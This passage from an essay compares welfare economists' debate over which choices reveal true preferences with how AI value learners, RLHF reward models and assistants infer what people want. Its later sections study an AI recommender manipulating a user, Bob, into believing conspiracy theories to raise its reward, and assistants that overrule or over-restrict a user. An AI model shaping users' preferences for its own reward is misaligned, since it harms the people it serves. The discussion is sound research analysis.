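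The ban fails Sugden's standard because it prevents exchanges that some shoppers and shops both want, however well informed the shoppers are. A subsidy leaves both bulbs on sale, but the taxes that pay for it take some of what people started with, which his strong criterion does not permit. Information takes nothing away, and most shoppers could presumably agree to a label that states running costs. The label might have little effect, however. When Allcott and Taubinsky tried information in four large home-improvement stores in 2011, it had no statistically significant effect on which bulbs people bought, and they could rule out an increase of much more than 5 percentage points in the fluorescent share.

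The United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 raises the same problem, but there is less evidence about people's choices. An analyst who keeps every cigarette purchase in the domain cannot count a restriction on sales as a benefit to the adults who would have bought cigarettes. An analyst who excludes purchases distorted by smoking cues might approve of the restriction if the remaining choices favour not smoking. Sugden's criterion counts against using date of birth to exclude willing adults from a market, although smokers who wish they had never started might agree to such a rule.

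### Financial education

Governments and employers also try to teach people to make better choices. Most evaluations test whether a course improves people's knowledge and whether it shifts their behaviour in the intended direction, usually towards saving more. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2022), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, compared two courses, one with practice and feedback and one without. The courses did equally well on both measures, but only the one with practice reduced people's average error.

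To measure error, they used the comparison that Sugden criticised, in which people value the same investment twice, once knowing its payout and once knowing only the interest rate. The size of the gap between the two valuations measures how much misunderstanding distorts a person's valuation, whether upwards or downwards.

A made-up example shows how the usual tests can miss this. Two savers would each pay $120 for an investment if they knew what it would pay out. When they are told only the interest rate, one offers $80 and the other $120, so the average offer is $100 and the average error is $20. After a course with practice, both understand compound interest and offer $120. After a course that mainly urges people to save, both raise their offers by $20, to $100 and $140. Both courses raise the average offer to $120. The first removes the error, but the second leaves the average error at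 $20, because one saver now offers too little and the other too much.

*A Method for Evaluating the Quality of Financial Decision Making* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, 2018), an earlier report on the research, describes a similar risk with the brief, rhetorical courses that adults often receive. These courses can change behaviour through mechanisms their designers did not intend, so they may not improve decisions even when they score well on the usual measures.

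The result depends on treating the valuation of the stated payout as correct. Ambuehl and colleagues prove that their measure still has a welfare interpretation when people have other biases, known or unknown. A planner can therefore use it without deciding whether someone who would pay only $120 for a distant $201 is too impatient. Fully purifying the savers' preferences would also require an answer to that question.

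An analyst who kept both valuations would say the investment was worth between $80 and $120 to the first saver. If it cost $100, P* would not rank buying it above keeping the money, so the analyst could not call a failure to buy it a mistake or say that the course with practice had corrected one. Sugden's objection would have the same effect wherever it holds. The course with practice would lose its advantage on this measure, though someone who wanted to understand compound interest would still have a reason to take it.

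## What the dispute means for AI systems that learn human preferences

Economists who evaluate a pension default or a savings course can say which choices they have left out and why. Engineers also have to decide which choices to leave out when they build a *value learner*, an AI system that infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback and acts on it. They often make this decision without discussion, by adopting a standard formula for human error.

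### Fixed goals and noisy choices

A system that learns human preferences usually represents what a person wants as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes a person's behaviour and searches for the reward function she seems to be pursuing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, annotators compare or rate a chatbot's answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their verdicts, and engineers train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

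People don't always take their best option, so the system needs an assumption about error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, Boltzmann rationality. The probability that someone makes a choice *c* is proportional to

exp(β*U*(*c*)),

where *U*(*c*) is the expected utility of that choice. The factor β, which has nothing to do with present bias here, measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and the higher it is, the fewer errors she makes.

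Joe takes whatever is at the front of the counter. Suppose the director puts fruit there on 73 days out of 100 and cake on the rest. If β is 1 and the system has no record of the display, it infers that fruit is worth 1 unit more to Joe than cake, because *e* ÷ (*e* + 1) ≈ 0.73. This estimate reflects how the director arranged the food rather than Joe's tastes.

Like preference purification, the method assumes one consistent ranking and treats departures from it as error. Some value learners resemble purification even more closely because they model particular biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that allows for false beliefs and present bias. In one test, an imaginary diner went to a doughnut shop more often than to a vegetarian café, and the program gave a 59 per cent probability that the diner preferred the café. Of 50 people who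 saw the same episodes, 54 per cent agreed. The program inferred the diner's "undiscounted preferences", so it applied the long-run criterion and is open to Bernheim's objection that some people may be happiest living in the moment.

Some economists now propose purification as an explicit goal for AI. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, cite Bernheim and Rangel and define a person's error as

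ε = D − D*,

where D is the decision she makes and D* is the one she would make if she understood it fully and had thought carefully about all the information she could get at the time. If she saves 3 per cent of her salary and would save 8 per cent on reflection, her error is −5 percentage points. They argue that nudges assume everyone errs in the same direction, while recommender systems assume that errors average out to zero. An AI adviser could instead help each person towards her own D*.

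To check whether users have reached D*, they suggest giving a small random sample more information and suggestions, since people who have reached it should be less inclined to change their minds. But a stubborn person would also pass this test. And if careful thought leaves two savings rates unranked, as it left cake and fruit unranked for SuperReasoner, there is no single D* to reach. Still, the proposal is less open to Sugden's objection than most, because the adviser leaves the final decision to the person.

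### Opposite goals and opposite errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a system could learn if it made no assumption about how people err. Let *R* be a person's reward function, *p* the way he turns it into choices (his *planner*) and π his behaviour, so that *p*(*R*) = π. Now let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then

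(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π,

so the opposite goals, pursued with the opposite errors, produce exactly the same behaviour.

If a man always picks fruit when he chooses a week ahead and chocolate when he chooses on the spot, at least three explanations fit his behaviour.

| Account | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse | Fruit more than chocolate | Takes the better snack a week ahead and the worse one on the spot |
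| Poor foresight | Chocolate more than fruit | Takes the worse snack a week ahead and the better one on the spot |
| Habit | Neither more than the other | Takes fruit a week ahead and chocolate on the spot, whatever he wants |

A system that accepted the impulse account would bring him fruit, and one that accepted the foresight account would bring him chocolate. More observations would not help the system choose between the accounts, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that it can predict his every choice.

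Choosing the simplest account is not a reliable way to find the right one, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate the account. Turning the impulse account into the foresight account takes only two minus signs, so their programs are about equally long. The habit account is among the shortest, because every account must contain enough to reproduce the person's behaviour and this one contains little else. A realistic account of human error would probably be much longer, because it would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate and for wine.

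Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but do not prove it. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest, but that would only build the answer into the language. They conclude that a value learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are claims about what people want or how they reason that cannot be learned from observation. They cite Paul Samuelson on revealed preference, and Slovic and Tversky's experiment on Savage's axiom, but not Bernheim and Rangel or Sugden. Their result still has the same form as Bernheim's example, in which Norman and Norma interpret a diner's two scores in opposite ways.

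Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) draw on this welfare economics in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They object that an analyst cannot work out which conditions are "ancillary" from preferences alone, so economists have to bring in outside judgements about human flourishing. They slightly misdescribe the method, saying that welfare economists exclude all choices made under ancillary conditions rather than only suspect ones. But their objection is sound, and Bernheim and Rangel could accept much of it because they already ask for evidence other than choices.

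Normative assumptions could come from the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call resource rationality. This idea would count against interpreting someone as reasoning perfectly in order to get the worst result, because that would take effort and gain nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply. It also seems unlikely to settle the snack example, because giving in to an impulse and failing to imagine next week's hunger both save effort, so the assumption excludes neither explanation.

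### Goals that are hidden and goals that may not exist

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a person has a reward function and show that his behaviour cannot reveal it. Sugden doubts that a person must have one. Suppose a perfect brain scan showed exactly how the man with the snacks makes decisions. It might show that he ranks fruit first and that hunger disrupts his reasoning, which would give the system the information it lacked. Or it might show that he attends to taste when hungry and to health when he is not, and that nothing else in his mind ranks the two snacks. In that case, Sugden's objection would still stand even with complete information about how the man decides.

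A normative assumption such as "trust the choice he makes in advance" may be right or wrong about the man's hidden ranking, if he has one. If he has none, the assumption can at best make his choices consistent, without showing what he really wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann come somewhat closer to Sugden's position when they discuss what makes an account of someone's goals reasonable. They take "reasonable" to mean that the account fits people's judgements about rationality, and they point out that these judgements vary between cultures and even with the order in which questions are asked. An account of the man's goals would therefore also contain information about whoever produced it.

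### Feedback that changes when people repeat it

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested how stable this feedback is, using two public collections of ratings on 100-point scales. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases where someone rated an identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points differently on separate occasions. One annotator gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases there was nothing to have a preference about, and that in 14 the annotator had constructed a preference on the spot. These shares depend on the researchers' reading of each case and describe only ratings selected for being inconsistent.

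The other collection, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. The same annotator's ratings of two requests with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of 281 comparisons. Wording is an ancillary condition here. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests, because the more consistent ones tended to rate requests as more harmful.

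Removing people who rate inconsistently resembles removing suspect choices from the welfare-relevant domain, but inconsistency is a weaker reason for removal than a misunderstanding. Someone who rated every request as extremely harmful would be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to decide which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the decisions over several sessions. On average, the 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the decision, and did so more often on hard ones. Some seemed to have adopted a simpler rule, while others varied without a clear pattern. The researchers want an AI system to follow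 real changes of mind and ignore changes caused by tiredness, but they accept that choices alone are poor evidence of which has occurred.

One way to avoid the problem is to keep only clear preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The researchers then tested models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better", since these judgements were more consistent. This makes the test more reliable but leaves out the close comparisons, where a system most needs guidance.

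In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifty participants to pick the better of two answers and then justify their choice. In four trials each, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 9 per cent of the swaps. Wu takes this as evidence that annotators construct their preferences. Participants may also have skimmed the text or trusted the screen, and a person can fail to recognise an answer she had good reason to choose. The study does show that a fluent justification is poor evidence of a settled preference.

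Wu also trained reward models on data with some labels reversed. Reversing 10 per cent of them lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so an ordinary check would probably miss the problem. With half the labels reversed, choosing the highest-scoring answer was no better than choosing at random, although the scores kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew.

People could instead tell a system in words what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared written instructions with past choices as guides for an AI agent that picked lotteries for people. About half the participants conveyed their preferences better through choices and a quarter through instructions, while the rest did equally well with both. A system therefore cannot resolve conflicts between words and choices by always trusting the same one.

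### Preferences that the system can change

An assistant that someone uses every day might change that person's tastes, which an economist studying snack choices usually doesn't do. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by giving a person a different reward function for each state of mind and letting the system's actions move her between these states. They cite economic work on changing tastes, including a paper by Bernheim and others on chosen preferences, but not Bernheim and Rangel or Sugden.

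In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he came to believe them. Showing him one scores −100 by his present reward function and +100 by the one he would have as a believer. Suppose showing him nothing scores 0. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur, three rounds of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the highest-scoring policy is to convert him.

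Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids that result, but if he starts out as a believer, the system will try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the criticism to preferences that people form while using a system. Satisfying a user's expressed preferences does not show whether an AI system served her or taught her to want what it provides. Sugden's account of choice strengthens this worry, because when a person has no settled ranking, even a small cue may determine what she asks for, and the system may control the cues.

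### Three designs for an assistant

Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Engineers could design the assistant to infer one hidden preference ranking, act only on rankings that hold across settings, or preserve her options.

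An assistant that infers one ranking can always give an answer, including about meals Alice has never mentioned, but someone must decide which of her two requests was the mistake. If she has no such ranking, the assistant will overrule her based on a preference she never had. Choosing one reward function to serve does not prevent unwanted influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that helped him become a poet would turn him into someone who wished it had not helped.

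Acting only where rankings agree corresponds roughly to P*, though Carroll and colleagues do not make the comparison. Under their version, the assistant may follow a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that cannot be improved on under any of those reward functions without doing worse under another. It could get Alice a discount that she would welcome in either frame of mind, but it could not choose between a salad and a burger. For Bob, it could do nothing. A single extreme state of mind can rule out an action, much as one peculiar setting can widen a range under P*. Unlike P*, the rule also favours inaction, even though a hungry Alice gets no lunch if the assistant does nothing.

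*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) simulated a less strict version of this caution. It compared an ordinary travel recommender with versions that abstained from giving advice more or less readily. The ordinary recommender left one of five types of simulated traveller worse off on average, while the cautious versions benefited every type to some degree. This is only modest support for holding back, because the simulated travellers had definite utilities for the recommender to serve, and Sugden's question is what to do when real people do not have them.

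An assistant can preserve a person's options without inferring a reward function. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains agents to increase how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Such an assistant might hand someone the key to a locked room without asking where she wants to go. This partly resembles Sugden's opportunity criterion, but his criterion applies to everyone's options together, whereas the assistant serves one user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping a user in this way can reduce the power of bystanders.

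Keeping every option open also has a drawback for Alice, because she asked the assistant to take one away, and an assistant that leaves them all open will order the burger. Sugden's approach has the same difficulty with people who want protection from their own later choices. When the assistant must pick one of two meals without consulting her, counting her options may not help, just as it did not help the planner with a mug and $5.

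An assistant can often consult Alice, though, which planners can rarely do. It could remind her of her earlier request and let her decide. That seems better than guessing, but the wording of the reminder may influence her answer, and frequent reminders would be a nuisance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on, rather than match anyone's preferences. These people would be somewhat like Sugden's citizens, who agree on rules before they know what they will want. Users might agree, for example, that an assistant should honour a request like Alice's for a day before she can cancel it. They would still have to decide the hard question of how long a past request should bind, but they could do so openly and in advance.

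### A fitted reward as a summary

Engineers may reply that they never claimed to have found a hidden self, and that a reward function can be useful simply because it is shorter than a list of what someone does in every situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who made this point in 2000 when they set out the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that a reward function is usually the more compact and robust description. If a system infers that a driver wants to reach the airport quickly, it can find a new route when a road closes, which it could not do by copying her usual turns.

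Ghafouri and colleagues accept a version of this reply. If an annotator prefers one answer to another in 75 per cent of contexts, they think training on that as a weak preference is defensible. They would not extend this to people who have no view, or to differences that only reflect the wording. The annotators also have to be representative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if engineers pool the judgements of unrepresentative contractors, the trained system follows an implicit rule for combining those judgements rather than society's preferences.

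The reply works as long as the reward function is used to predict behaviour or to pursue an undisputed goal, such as reaching the airport. It is less helpful when the system has to choose a snack for the man who picks fruit in advance and chocolate on the spot. The impulse and foresight accounts describe his behaviour equally well, so an engineer who uses one of them to decide what the man gets is making a judgement about what is good for him.
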